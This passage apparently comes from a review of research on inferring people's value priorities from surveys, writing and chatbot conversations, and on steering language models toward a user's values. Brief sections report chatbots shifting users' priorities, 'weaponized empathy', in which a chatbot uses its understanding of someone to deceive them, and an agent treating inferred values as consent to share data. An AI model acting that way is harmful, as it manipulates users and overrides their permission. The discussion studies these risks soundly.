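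Most errors had less effect than that. The researchers ran the combined method once with the annotators' labels and once with the classifier's, and each person's two rankings were 1.88 apart on average, slightly less than the distance produced by reversing one pair of values. The standard deviation was 2.88, larger than the average, so the rankings must have changed little or not at all for many participants and a lot for some.

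The average of 1.88 is much smaller than the 8.0 between the rankings from choices and from justifications. Even allowing for the ties that inflate the 8.0, deciding which kind of evidence to trust seems to matter more for this survey than correcting the classifier's remaining mistakes. But the average would probably be higher for an agent reading new justifications, because the researchers calculated 1.88 by training the classifier on all the justifications and then having it label those same texts, whereas the F1 of 0.64 came from texts outside its training data.

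The figure also depends on the annotators' labels being correct. When five students labelled 50 justifications from this survey using a longer list of values, their agreement was close to chance. Different annotators might therefore also have changed the rankings, perhaps by more than the classifier did.

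## Estimating priorities from free text and conversation

The energy survey gave everyone the same six options and asked for reasons. A personal assistant may instead have only a year of someone's messages, mostly about everyday matters. It would have to find the sentences that express a value, decide whether the writer supports that value, and then rank the writer's values. Language models can attempt all three steps, but ranking is by far the hardest to get right.

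### Generative psychometrics

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, describe a way to measure people's values from text they have already written. Instead of asking people to rate ready-made statements, as a questionnaire does, generative psychometrics extracts the statements from a person's own writing, in three steps:

1. A program cuts the text into segments and has GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, turn each one into short statements of how the writer sees things. Each statement should express a single view and make sense without the rest of the text. An example is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities."
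2. ValueLlama, a model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers trained for this purpose, estimates whether each value is relevant to each statement, and whether the statement supports or opposes it.
3. The program averages the scores for each value over all the person's statements.

ValueLlama scores a statement only if the probability that the value is relevant exceeds 0.5 and the statement takes a side. The score is then

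w = p(support) − p(oppose)

Suppose a blogger makes three statements relevant to achievement, which score 0.9, 0.7 and −0.4. Her score for achievement is the average, 0.4. A value she never mentions has no score, rather than a score of zero. Researchers can add a value to the list by naming it, so the method would work with lists written for one decision.

The method can detect values that a word list would miss. In one example, a student writes happily about a teacher's praise and doing well in an exam. The method detects achievement, although the student uses none of the words listed for that value. The word list instead picks up "friendly" and "goal", which describe the student's deskmate.

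Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 statements about 50 values that it had not seen in training. It correctly judged whether a statement was relevant to a value 90.0% of the time, and whether the statement supported or opposed the value 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The statements came from psychological questionnaires, which are written to express each value clearly. Of the 200 statements, 146 support their value, so a program that always answered "support" would be right 73% of the time.

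Ordinary text is harder to label. Chetvergov and colleagues used two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, to select their Russian texts, and the models agreed on only about a third of the texts that both labelled. That task was also more demanding, since ValueLlama had to choose one of ten values, while GPT-4.1-mini could answer that none applied.

The researchers then applied the whole method to 791 blogs. In 86.6% of cases, the score for a single statement was consistent with the blogger's overall score for that value, which they take as evidence of stability. But the overall score is an average of those same statements, so some agreement is guaranteed, and it is perfect when a blogger mentions a value only once.

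Ye and colleagues also compared their results with those from an established word list. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the correlations between the two methods were between 0.04 and 0.09. They accept that these are weak, but count them as support because they are positive, as the theory predicts. This seems too generous to me, because chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.07 in a sample of this size. The correlations could be weak because the word list measures values poorly, but then the comparison can't support the new method either.

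Two other checks were more encouraging. Most values fell roughly where Schwartz's circle places them, though conservation was farther from the other three groups than it should have been. Men and women also each scored higher on the values that earlier research associates with their own gender. However, both checks concern groups, and a method could pass them while misjudging many individuals.

In their main results, Ye and colleagues don't compare any blogger's scores with a questionnaire the same blogger filled in. They used questionnaires only when measuring the values of language models. The method may work well for people, but these tests don't show that it ranks one person's values correctly.

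### Mentioning a value often and ranking it highly

A program could also count how often someone mentions each value, but people talk most about whatever is on their minds. Suppose Ben's rent has just gone up. Over a month he sends a chatbot twenty messages about money and two about his family. He then turns down a better-paid job abroad to stay near his mother, who is ill. A count would rank wealth above family, even though Ben gave up higher pay to be near his mother.

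Averaging avoids this particular mistake. If Ben's statements about money average 0.6 and those about his family average 0.9, family ranks first even though he rarely mentions it.

But an average of these scores doesn't measure priority either, because each score reflects ValueLlama's confidence that a statement supports a value, not how much the writer cares about it. "I like the trees in my street" and "I gave up my career to protect this forest" might both score 0.95 for nature. Someone whose only remark about nature was the first could end up with nature at the top of their ranking. The formula scores each value separately, so the scores don't measure relative importance, although Ye and colleagues describe them that way.

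Ben's refusal of the job is the best evidence of his ranking, because he had to choose between two things he wanted. Neither the count nor the average gives his message about it any extra weight. A language model could search for similar messages, but a month of casual conversation may contain very few.

### Predicting a person's other answers

Researchers can test a model's understanding of someone without knowing that person's true ranking, by asking it to predict views it has not seen the person express. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics, trust and other subjects. They rewrote the possible answers to 253 questions as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death".

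For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 statements the person had chosen and then predicted their answers to 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions. They used two versions of the answers, one that kept the survey's finer distinctions and one that merged similar answers.

| Method | Merged answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
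| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| The most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 200 of a person's own statements, GPT-4o did worse at predicting that person's answers than a method that always gave the most common answer among other respondents. On the detailed answers, it did worse with the statements than with demographics alone. The simple methods had an advantage because they used the answers of about 92,000 other respondents, which GPT-4o was not given.

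The statements did contain useful information. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the answers of up to 1,600 people per question, learned to use them and slightly outperformed the method that looked for similar people among all the respondents. Without this training, models in 2024 apparently could not work out how one opinion relates to another, though newer models might do better.

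The benefit of the statements also depended heavily on the subject. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values from 37% to 73%, but accuracy stayed at 58% on economic values and fell from 80% to 79% on happiness and well-being. An assistant that predicts its user's religious views well may therefore predict the same user's views on economic policy poorly.

With merged answers, GPT-4o did surprisingly well when given demographics such as a person's age, scoring 60.3%, compared with 60.6% when given 50 of the person's opinions. Adding demographics to 200 opinions did not significantly improve its predictions. A person's opinions seem to contain much of the information in their demographics, but a model needs many opinions before they become clearly more useful than demographics.

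These tests measure how accurately a model predicts people's answers, and a model can predict accurately without ranking their values correctly, as with the simulated drivers in Shanghai. For example, it might learn that people who pray often tend to oppose divorce without identifying any value behind both answers.

### Short written profiles

A short description of someone's values is easier to inspect than 200 survey answers or the internal workings of a trained model. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a description could be used instead to predict how that person rates things. One language model writes a profile from some of a person's ratings, such as judgements of whether messages are offensive. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from the profile alone.

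The researchers trained the second model, a version of Google's Gemma 2, on half of the raters in each data set and tested it on the other half. They measured how much a profile improved its predictions by comparing its average loss with and without the profile. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the rating the person chose.

Suppose a rater calls a message offensive. Without information about the rater, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69. With the profile, the probability rises to 0.70 and the loss falls to 0.36, a gain of 0.34 after rounding. With the rater's original ratings, the probability is 0.75 and the gain is 0.41. The profile therefore keeps 0.34/0.41, or about 83%, of the usable information.

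Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on each of the four larger data sets. In one of these, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a separate "rater", so the result for real people rests on the other three, which cover political opinions, hate speech and toxic chatbot replies.

Profiles contained more usable information than demographics in four of the five data sets that had both, and demographics generally added little in those four. The exception was the survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was a strong predictor. Demographics also predicted political and social attitudes fairly well in the World Values Survey. A developer might do nearly as well with demographics as with profiles on questions that divide people along party lines, but probably not on what someone finds offensive.

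The researchers also replaced individual profiles with a few shared ones. For toxicity, assigning each person to one of two profiles kept 60% of the usable information. Eight profiles did about as well as giving everybody their own. The groups cut across age, country and other demographic categories. Eight profiles were also enough for political opinions, but those groups followed ideology closely, and one consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives.

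The profiles affect predictions in understandable ways. For instance, a profile that stressed individual liberty led the model to predict that the person would approve of refusing a vaccine. But a profile written from ratings of toxic messages may contain phrases like "high tolerance for offensive language", which describe how someone rates messages without explaining why. One tolerant rater may care about free speech, while another isn't bothered by insults. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values could explain the same ratings and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

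A profile in ordinary language can list a person's values without ranking them. Someone could read that they care about both fairness and liberty, agree, and still not know what the assistant would do when the two conflict. Longer profiles are also harder for models to use. In *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best models chose the answer that suited a user less than 75% of the time when given the full profile, compared with over 99% on the same questions when given only the relevant parts.

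### People judge what a chatbot inferred

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked people whether they recognised themselves in the values inferred from their conversations, though predictions can also be tested without asking. Twenty people with an average age of 23 chatted for about a month with a bot called Day. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to behave like a curious friend rather than to ask about values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each about their work, studies, games and relationships.

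Each participant also completed Schwartz's 57-question survey for the nineteen values. A language model then read the participant's chats and answered the same questions on their behalf.

The model's answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. If both had answered at random, they would have matched 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The model clearly did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

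Estimates can also be close to people's priorities without distinguishing one person from another. The researchers calculated a weighted kappa for each value, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Independence of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

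The model's scores for independence of thought were within a point of participants' own ratings three-quarters of the time, yet its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because most participants rated the value highly and the model gave most of them a high score, so its scores were close even though it couldn't tell who cared more. Its humility scores were further off, but they were better at distinguishing participants who valued humility more from those who valued it less.

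When Yun and colleagues aggregated the scores by value, the rank correlation between the model's answers and the participants' was about 0.58. Some of that correlation could come from general knowledge of how people rank values, since giving everyone the same typical profile could also produce a positive correlation. The main comparison doesn't include such a baseline. The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

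The participants then compared two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from their chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the twenty preferred the questionnaire chart. Two of the other five blamed the way they had filled in the questionnaire. One had misread some questions, and the other, who was Korean, thought people from her country tended to choose middle answers.

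The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard. *Value Portrait* (2025) defends self-report as one of the most practical ways to measure values, partly because people do not always act on what they value. But it accepts that people may lack self-awareness. When the chats and the questionnaire disagree, the chats are not necessarily wrong, though most of these participants found the questionnaire's picture of them more recognisable.

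It was also much quicker. In another part of the study, language models answered questions about topics such as the responsibilities of wealthy people as if they were the participant. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the researchers had produced it.

| What the model used | Average rating, converted to 0–100% |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
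| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 35% |

The questionnaire took about twenty minutes and gave the model only nineteen numbers, while participants spent an average of 3.3 hours chatting. The small advantage of the chats may not reflect better knowledge of people's values, because participants judged style and content together, and a model that has read someone's messages can copy their favourite expressions.

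Some errors came from giving too much weight to a detail. One participant rated the importance of wealth at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. Another described herself as shy, so the model gave her the highest score for wanting to avoid public shame. She had given herself a 3 and said she didn't much care what other people thought.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This is weaker evidence than the blind comparison, because participants had already read the model's explanations, which had changed how some of them saw themselves. The participants were also young, comfortable with technology and recruited through the researchers' networks, so the model might have inferred other people's values less accurately, or other people might have been harder to convince.

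### What silence shows

One participant had rated the security and stability of his country a 5, but the model gave it a 2, explaining that he didn't really think about it. In fact, the subject had never come up. He seemed to accept the explanation after reading it, but people can value their country's stability without thinking about it, and those who live in a stable country may rarely have a reason to bring it up.

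Another participant hadn't discussed national security either, but the model rated its importance to him as 5, the same rating he gave. It based this on the combination of his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. A person can therefore give evidence of a value without discussing it directly, so it is important to distinguish values for which the model has indirect evidence from those for which it has none.

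How much a lack of evidence shows depends on how likely the person was to mention the value if they held it. Let a be the probability that someone who holds the value would mention it, and b the probability that someone who doesn't hold it would. Then

odds after silence = odds before silence × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

Suppose we start with even odds that a person cares a lot about national security. In a month of casual chat, perhaps 10% of people who care would mention it, compared with 5% of those who don't. If the person doesn't mention it, the probability that they care falls only from 50% to 49%, so their silence is almost no evidence that they don't care.

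Failing to mention a value can be stronger evidence that someone doesn't care about it when they are explaining a specific decision. Suppose that 70% of people who care about mental health would mention it when explaining their view on visits to nursing homes, compared with 10% of other people. If someone gives a reason and leaves it out, the probability that they care falls from 50% to 25%. Liscio and colleagues therefore had some reason to treat an omitted value as less important in the energy survey, because people were explaining particular choices. The same rule would be much less reliable for casual conversation.

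When a text doesn't mention a value, generative psychometrics leaves that value unmeasured, which is more cautious than giving it a low score. The resulting ranking is incomplete, which is inconvenient for an agent that has to act, but a low score could lead the agent to sacrifice something its user cares about.

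## Letting people check and correct what was inferred

If an agent can't tell from a person's silence whether they value national security, it can ask. Liscio and colleagues think agents will generally have to ask, because software that works only from recorded behaviour is unlikely to estimate values well. They propose hybrid intelligence, in which people and AI systems make up for each other's weaknesses. Software can read thousands of comments, and the people who wrote them can point out where it has misinterpreted them.

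One reason is that values are often implicit, so a value may leave no clear trace in someone's choices or justifications, in which case a better classifier wouldn't help. The other reason is that values can emerge while people are thinking about or discussing a decision, so the agent may be trying to infer a ranking that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether there is a ranking to recover

Liscio's dissertation came with ten propositions for debate, the first of which is that "value preferences are constructed at the time of the decision-making." The dissertation does not prove this. If it is true, an agent cannot discover how Amber ranks freedom and safety on face masks before she has considered the question. Her answer would help create the ranking, so there would be no earlier ranking to check it against.

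The usual reply is that value priorities are fairly stable. *Deflecting the Value Compass* summarises research finding that a person's overall ranking of values changes gradually over years, while the priorities that guide a particular judgement depend more on the situation. The paper also cites a review of 25 experiments aimed at changing people's priorities, which had small to medium effects. One 30-minute exercise had an effect that researchers could still detect four weeks later. But these exercises deliberately drew attention to particular values or made people dissatisfied with their own, so they show that priorities can change but not that people construct them afresh for each decision.

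Both sides could be partly right, since Amber may bring stable tendencies to the mask question and still have to work out what they imply for a rule she has never considered. Her agent could ask her for a ranking and ask again a month later, without discussing masks in between. If the answers match, she probably has a stable preference about this decision that the agent can estimate, although she might just remember what she said. If they differ, the agent should treat her latest answer as provisional and check it before acting.

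### Finding the fault in Amber's value system

Liscio places Amber in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. Citizens, health-care providers and small businesses discuss proposals and vote on them, while artificial agents moderate. Software first estimates each participant's values from their behaviour on the platform, and Amber's agent then checks with her whether the estimate of her values is right.

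Suppose the estimate ranks economic prosperity above mental health, and Amber says this is wrong. Her objection doesn't show which of the three steps failed. The table gives an invented example of each failure.

| Where the fault lies | What might have happened | What the agent could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The value list | Amber cares most about families being able to meet, which is not on the list | Did anything matter to you that this list leaves out? |
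| The reading of her words | She wrote that her grandmother had had no visitors since March, and the classifier labelled this as safety from infection | Were you worried about infection here, or about loneliness? |
| The estimated ranking | The list and labels are right, but the program gave too much weight to her vote to reopen shops | If only one were possible, would you reopen shops or allow visits to nursing homes? |

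If the agent asks only the last question, it may correct the ranking but leave a misreading in place, and then misread Amber's next comment in the same way.

Some corrections also affect more people than others. A new ranking affects only Amber, but a corrected label can become a training example and change how the classifier labels other people's comments. If she adds a value to the list, the program has to reprocess everyone's comments and add that value to every ranking. That is a lot of work, but it would give citizens a say over the list, which they did not have in Axies.

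Amber may have written too little, in which case the agent should ask her for another reason. Liscio also wants participants to discuss changes to the system with one another, such as teaching the classifier a minority language or giving stated reasons more weight than votes. He does not want software to make these changes by itself. Once the agents have checked everyone's value systems, officials would receive an anonymous summary.

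He does not settle how much checking is enough. Possible criteria include participants' approval, the time they have to spend, and whether further rounds still change the results.

### Choosing whom to question first

The consultation is hypothetical, but Liscio and colleagues tested one part of the procedure, deciding whom to question first. Their disambiguation strategy starts with the people whose choices imply a value ranking furthest from the one their justifications imply. The order matters because not everyone will be available, and extra questions may discourage people from taking part.

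If the program misread a justification, the person can correct the label. If the conflict is real, the agent could help the person reflect and let them change their choices or add reasons.

The researchers tested the strategy on the energy survey as a form of active learning, in which a program selects the examples it most needs people to label. After setting some participants aside for testing, they proceeded as follows:

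1. They trained a classifier on the labelled justifications of 10% of the remaining participants.
2. The classifier predicted labels for everyone else's justifications.
3. For each of these people, the program estimated one ranking from choices alone and another from the predicted labels alone, then measured the distance between the two.
4. It obtained the correct labels for the 39 people with the largest distances, about 5% of those available, and trained the classifier again.

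The program repeated the last three steps for several rounds. The researchers compared this strategy with choosing 39 people at random and with uncertainty sampling, a standard method that selects the texts whose labels the classifier predicts with the least confidence. Uncertainty sampling chose 145 justifications a round, regardless of who had written them.

The disambiguation strategy did no better than either alternative. With all three strategies, the classifier came close to its best F1 score, 0.64, after training on about 30% of the justifications. The estimated rankings also improved at similar rates. With about 15% of the justifications, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

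One possible explanation they give is that the quality of the rankings depended mainly on how many justifications the classifier labelled correctly, and with so little data the classifier learned at about the same rate from any selection. Another is that the distance between rankings may be a poor way to choose whom to question, because the two rankings were far apart for many participants even with the annotators' labels.

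The strategy also tended to choose people who had written little, and correcting the label on someone's only sentence reveals little about values they didn't mention. Asking them for another reason might have helped more, but that wasn't possible in the experiment.

When the strategy selected a participant, the program looked up the labels that annotators had already given to that person's justifications instead of asking the person any questions. These labels can correct a classifier's mistake, but they cannot show that the annotators misunderstood the participant or lead the participant to reconsider a choice. The null result is therefore about the order in which to label old survey answers, and is only weak evidence about whether questioning people would improve the estimates.

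The scoring was not ideal either. The researchers compared the rankings with ones based on labels from a classifier trained on all the data. That classifier made mistakes, so a strategy could lose points where it was right and the classifier was wrong.

A live version of the strategy might also train the classifier on unusual people or careless answers, because it seeks out the largest conflicts. Liscio and colleagues think consulting the participants would help, and they suggest letting people adjust their rankings directly.

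### When the conversation changes the answer

A conversation meant to reveal someone's priorities can also shift them, a problem that stored labels don't have. *Deflecting the Value Compass* measured such a shift in 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered 19 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire.

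For the second dilemma, 150 participants first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots' instructions named no values and prohibited recommendations.

The researchers calculated how much more importance each person gave to personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) than to social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). They then compared the changes in the two groups:

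effect = change in the chat group − change in the reading group

For example, if the score rose by 0.3 in the chat group and fell by 0.1 in the reading group, the effect would be 0.4. The measured effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three chatbots moved people towards personal values, mainly self-enhancement. After the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

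Amber's agent would probably ask about her values during or just after a discussion, when a shift like this is largest. It could ask again some days later, before they discuss the subject again. Asking whether she liked or trusted the agent would not reveal the shift, since participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict how far their priorities moved.

In the experiment, unlike in Amber's case, participants were advising strangers, and the chatbots didn't ask participants about their values or suggest a ranking. An agent that suggests a ranking could have more influence. For example, a participant in the study by Yun and colleagues seemed to accept a description of his values that the model had based only on his silence.

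Agreement is weak evidence if people also tend to agree with mistakes. Suppose the inferred ranking has a 50% chance of being right, and Amber would accept a correct ranking 90% of the time. If she would accept a wrong one only 10% of the time, her agreement raises that 50% chance to 90%. If the agent's explanation is so persuasive that she would accept a wrong one 60% of the time, her agreement raises it only to 60%.

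The agent could reduce this effect by asking for her own ranking before it shows the inferred one. It could also show her two rankings without saying which one it had inferred, much as Yun and colleagues did with their charts.

### People who misreport their values

People may also mislead an agent deliberately. They have the strongest reason to do so in a public consultation, where their answers affect a policy that applies to everyone. Suppose three residents rate the importance of safety from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 4, 5 and 6. An egalitarian rule picks the number that minimises the largest distance to any resident, which is 5. If the third resident says 8, the rule picks 6, which is what that resident wanted. A utilitarian rule that minimises the total distance would pick 5 in both cases.

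Letting people correct an estimate makes this kind of manipulation easier. If the agent explains how it turned Amber's words into a ranking, she can spot a mistake, but she can also see what to write to get a different result. Hiding the explanation would prevent the manipulation but would also make honest corrections harder.

Liscio suggests designing consultations that give people an incentive to tell the truth, and measuring how well each step works as more participants give false answers. He presents both as problems for future research and does not estimate how often people would misreport.

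People have much less reason to deceive a personal assistant, because deceiving it would get them worse help. They might still describe themselves as more generous or less interested in money than they are. Yun and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots can reduce people's tendency to give socially acceptable answers, which would be an advantage over a human interviewer.

### Inference without consent

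An agent that infers people's values without asking them questions avoids influencing their answers, but they may not know it is doing so. Yun and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred sensitive personal attributes from ordinary text about as well as people could, at a fraction of the cost. Liscio warns that an authoritarian government could try to identify members of a persecuted minority by looking for people whose values differ from what it expects. Poor accuracy would not protect anyone, because the government might act on a mistaken profile and the person would have no chance to correct it.

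A company could use the same information for persuasion. Yun and colleagues call it "weaponized empathy" when a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them. Another of Liscio's propositions for debate is that an AI system's recommendations become more persuasive when it explains them in terms of values. An assistant that tells Amber a train suits her concern for the environment may help her judge the recommendation, but a ticket seller could tell her the same thing to sell her a more expensive journey. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites evidence that messages written by language models can have lasting effects on people's political views. Whether knowing a person's values would make such messages more effective is a separate question.

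Besides consent and a way to dispute the results, Liscio suggests regulations could require each person's value system to stay with their own agent, so that authorities receive only combined results. This would protect people less in small groups, where combined results can reveal a lot about each member.

He also discusses a broader idea of consent, which considers whether an action fits a person's values as well as whether they gave permission. It would be dangerous for an agent to substitute its own inferences about a person's values for their permission. If it wrongly concluded that Amber cares little about privacy, it could share her data as if she had consented.

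People can object to an inference only if they can see it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reviews earlier studies of the profiles that advertisers and social media companies build. In those studies, users were often surprised by what the companies had inferred, and looked at their profiles to understand or change the entries. Several AI platforms now let users read and delete what the system remembers about them.

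Deleting a memory may not correct a value inferred from it. If Amber deletes a note saying that she opposed reopening businesses, a ranking based on that note may remain, and an agent with access to her old messages could infer the ranking again. For her correction to last, the agent has to record it and give it priority over later guesses from the same evidence.

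## From an inferred value system to an agent's behaviour

Suppose Amber asks her agent to book a trip. The agent has a value system that she accepts, in which sustainability ranks above convenience. To choose how she should travel, it also needs information about how well each option serves each value and how much convenience she would give up for sustainability. The scores in the table are invented, and a negative score means that the option works against the value.

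| | Sustainability | Convenience | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Plane | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 put sustainability first, and so do weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the agent should book the plane with the first pair and the train with the second. The choice changes when the weight on sustainability is about 0.65, and Amber's could be above or below that.

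An agent could avoid weights by always choosing the best option for the top value and using the other values only to break ties. It would then choose a two-day train journey for Amber even if that saved only a gram of carbon dioxide.

### What an option does for a value

People can disagree about the scores in the table as much as about the weights. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues therefore define a value system more broadly in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024). Besides the values and their ranking, it includes the available options and the degree to which a person thinks each option promotes or demotes each value. The value-option matrix from the energy survey is a crude version of this definition because it records those degrees only as ones and zeros. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use functions that assign such degrees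 but seldom define the functions mathematically.

Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, do give a definition. Each value v assigns two scores between −1 and 1 to an action a in a context c, one for doing it and one for not doing it. The scores must satisfy

v⁺(a, c) × v⁻(a, c) ≤ 0

so a value cannot approve of both, or condemn both. For someone who witnesses a road accident, benevolence gives helping a positive score and failing to help a negative one.

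People who rank values the same way can still disagree about these scores. In an example from Abia and colleagues, two people both put security first, but one wants citizens to own guns for protection and the other wants strict gun control. An agent given only their rankings would assume they agree. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value into public and private security, which means revising the list of values.

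### Choosing rules for a group

Some researchers use value rankings to choose norms, meaning rules of behaviour for a group. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) describes a method that uses a ranking to give each value a number, then adds up the numbers of the values that each norm supports. Suppose the top value gets 3 and the next gets 2. Two norms that support the lower value then score 4 in total and beat a single norm that supports the top one. If the top value gets 5 instead, the single norm wins. As with Amber's trip, the choice depends on the numbers even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

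Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also consider how strongly each norm promotes a value and which norms are inconsistent with one another. They write the choice of norms as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Their tests measured how hard these problems were to solve, so they don't show whether people would want to live under the chosen norms.

When the members of a group rank values differently, someone has to merge their rankings before an agent can use them. Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the result that minimises the sum of everyone's distances from it, with each distance raised to a power p. Suppose five residents rate the importance of safety at 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9. When p is 1, the utilitarian solution is 3, and it would stay at 3 even if the last resident's rating rose to 100. As p approaches infinity, only the largest distance matters,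 and the egalitarian solution is 5.5, halfway between the lowest and highest ratings. Abia and colleagues recommend the majority-leaning solution for populations whose members largely agree. Where a minority has needs that others don't share, such as replacing steps with ramps, they recommend protecting the worst-off, but warn that the result can be far from what most people want. In the safety example, the egalitarian solution is at least 2.5 points away from every resident's rating.

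Even a well-chosen rule can conflict with a member's values. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, give the example of mandatory vaccination for people who object to it. An agent acting for such a person has to choose between the rule and its user's values, and a ranking of those values does not settle that choice. Ajmeri and colleagues want organisations to monitor these conflicts and revise their rules accordingly. Compliance is a poor guide to whether a conflict exists, since people may obey a rule only because they fear the penalty. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a system.

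### Giving a model a user's profile

A developer who wants a language model to follow one person's values can describe them in the prompt. EVALUESTEER, the benchmark in which models did worse with a full profile than with only its relevant parts, tests whether this works. Ghate and colleagues took 18 sets of real answers from the World Values Survey and combined each with 16 invented sets of style preferences, such as whether answers should be warm or cold, and concise or verbose. A full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. GPT-4o answered questions that people had asked chatbots, taking opposite sides on a value, and rewrote the answers in different styles. Four general-purpose language models and two reward models, which are trained to predict preferences, then had to choose the answer that suited the user in 165,888 pairs.

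Accuracy was 42% without information about the user, slightly worse than guessing, and about 75% for the best model with the full profile. This is good evidence that an agent needs to know something about its user's values, as Liscio and colleagues claim. But the models received a long list of survey answers, with no ranking of named values, so the result doesn't show that an agent needs such a ranking.

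The score of over 99% with only the relevant statements is partly due to selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given those statements. The gap still shows that models often failed to find or use the right statement among 200. A short list of values written for the specific decision might avoid this problem, but the experiment did not include one.

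Even without a profile, all six models tended to choose answers that treated God as unimportant and showed little national pride or respect for authority. When they were given a profile, this secular bias made them only 1 or 2 percentage points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

Style was a bigger problem. In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. If the prompt did not say which mattered more, the models favoured the matching style by an average of 33 percentage points. The bias remained even when Ghate and colleagues balanced the profiles by including four statements of each kind. A religious user who likes warm, concise answers might therefore get one that has the right style but dismisses religion. Telling the models to put values first improved their accuracy. Asking some of them to reason step by step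 also helped, raising GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 or 6 points when it had information about values.

Choosing between two finished answers is easier than writing one, and much easier than acting on someone's behalf for a month. Ghate and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how well the models could be steered in practice.

### Keeping to a value during a conversation

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps to a value over ten turns of conversation. They wrote five scenarios in which self-direction conflicts with security and five in which universalism conflicts with power. A Gemma 4 model played the user, and the assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B. They could instruct the simulated user to push for either value, and steer the assistant towards the same value or its opposite.

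They compared four ways of steering. The simplest is an instruction in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. An adaptive version adds a reminder whenever another model judges that the assistant is drifting. The other two methods change the numbers inside the network while it writes. A language model represents text at each layer as a vector h of activations. The researchers subtracted the average vector for texts that express one value from the average for texts that express its opposite, which gave a direction a, and then added a multiple of it:

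h′ = h + α × a

A larger α steers harder. The adaptive version of this method reduces α when the activations already point in the intended direction.

The researchers ran each of the 570 combinations of model, scenario, method and instructions five times. To measure the results, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each of Schwartz's ten values. A conversation's score at each turn was the probe's estimate for one value minus its estimate for the opposing value.

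Before any steering, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant generally moved towards it. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favoured prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases, whether the user or the steering was pushing for it.

A similar conflict could arise if Amber's agent wrongly inferred that she puts self-direction first, while everything she says in the conversation favours security. With an instruction in the system prompt, all three models still favoured self-direction on average, so she could not count on correcting the mistake just by talking.

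The averages don't show how much the scores changed between turns. In those same conversations, Qwen's score in favour of self-direction was 2.10 after the first turn, but between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. Researchers who tested only single replies would have concluded that the steering worked.

A model could also drift back to its own tendency even when the profile in its instructions was correct and the user kept asking for the same thing. With the smaller Llama model, both called for power, and the assistant moved towards power for three or four turns. By the seventh turn, it was expressing universalism more strongly again.

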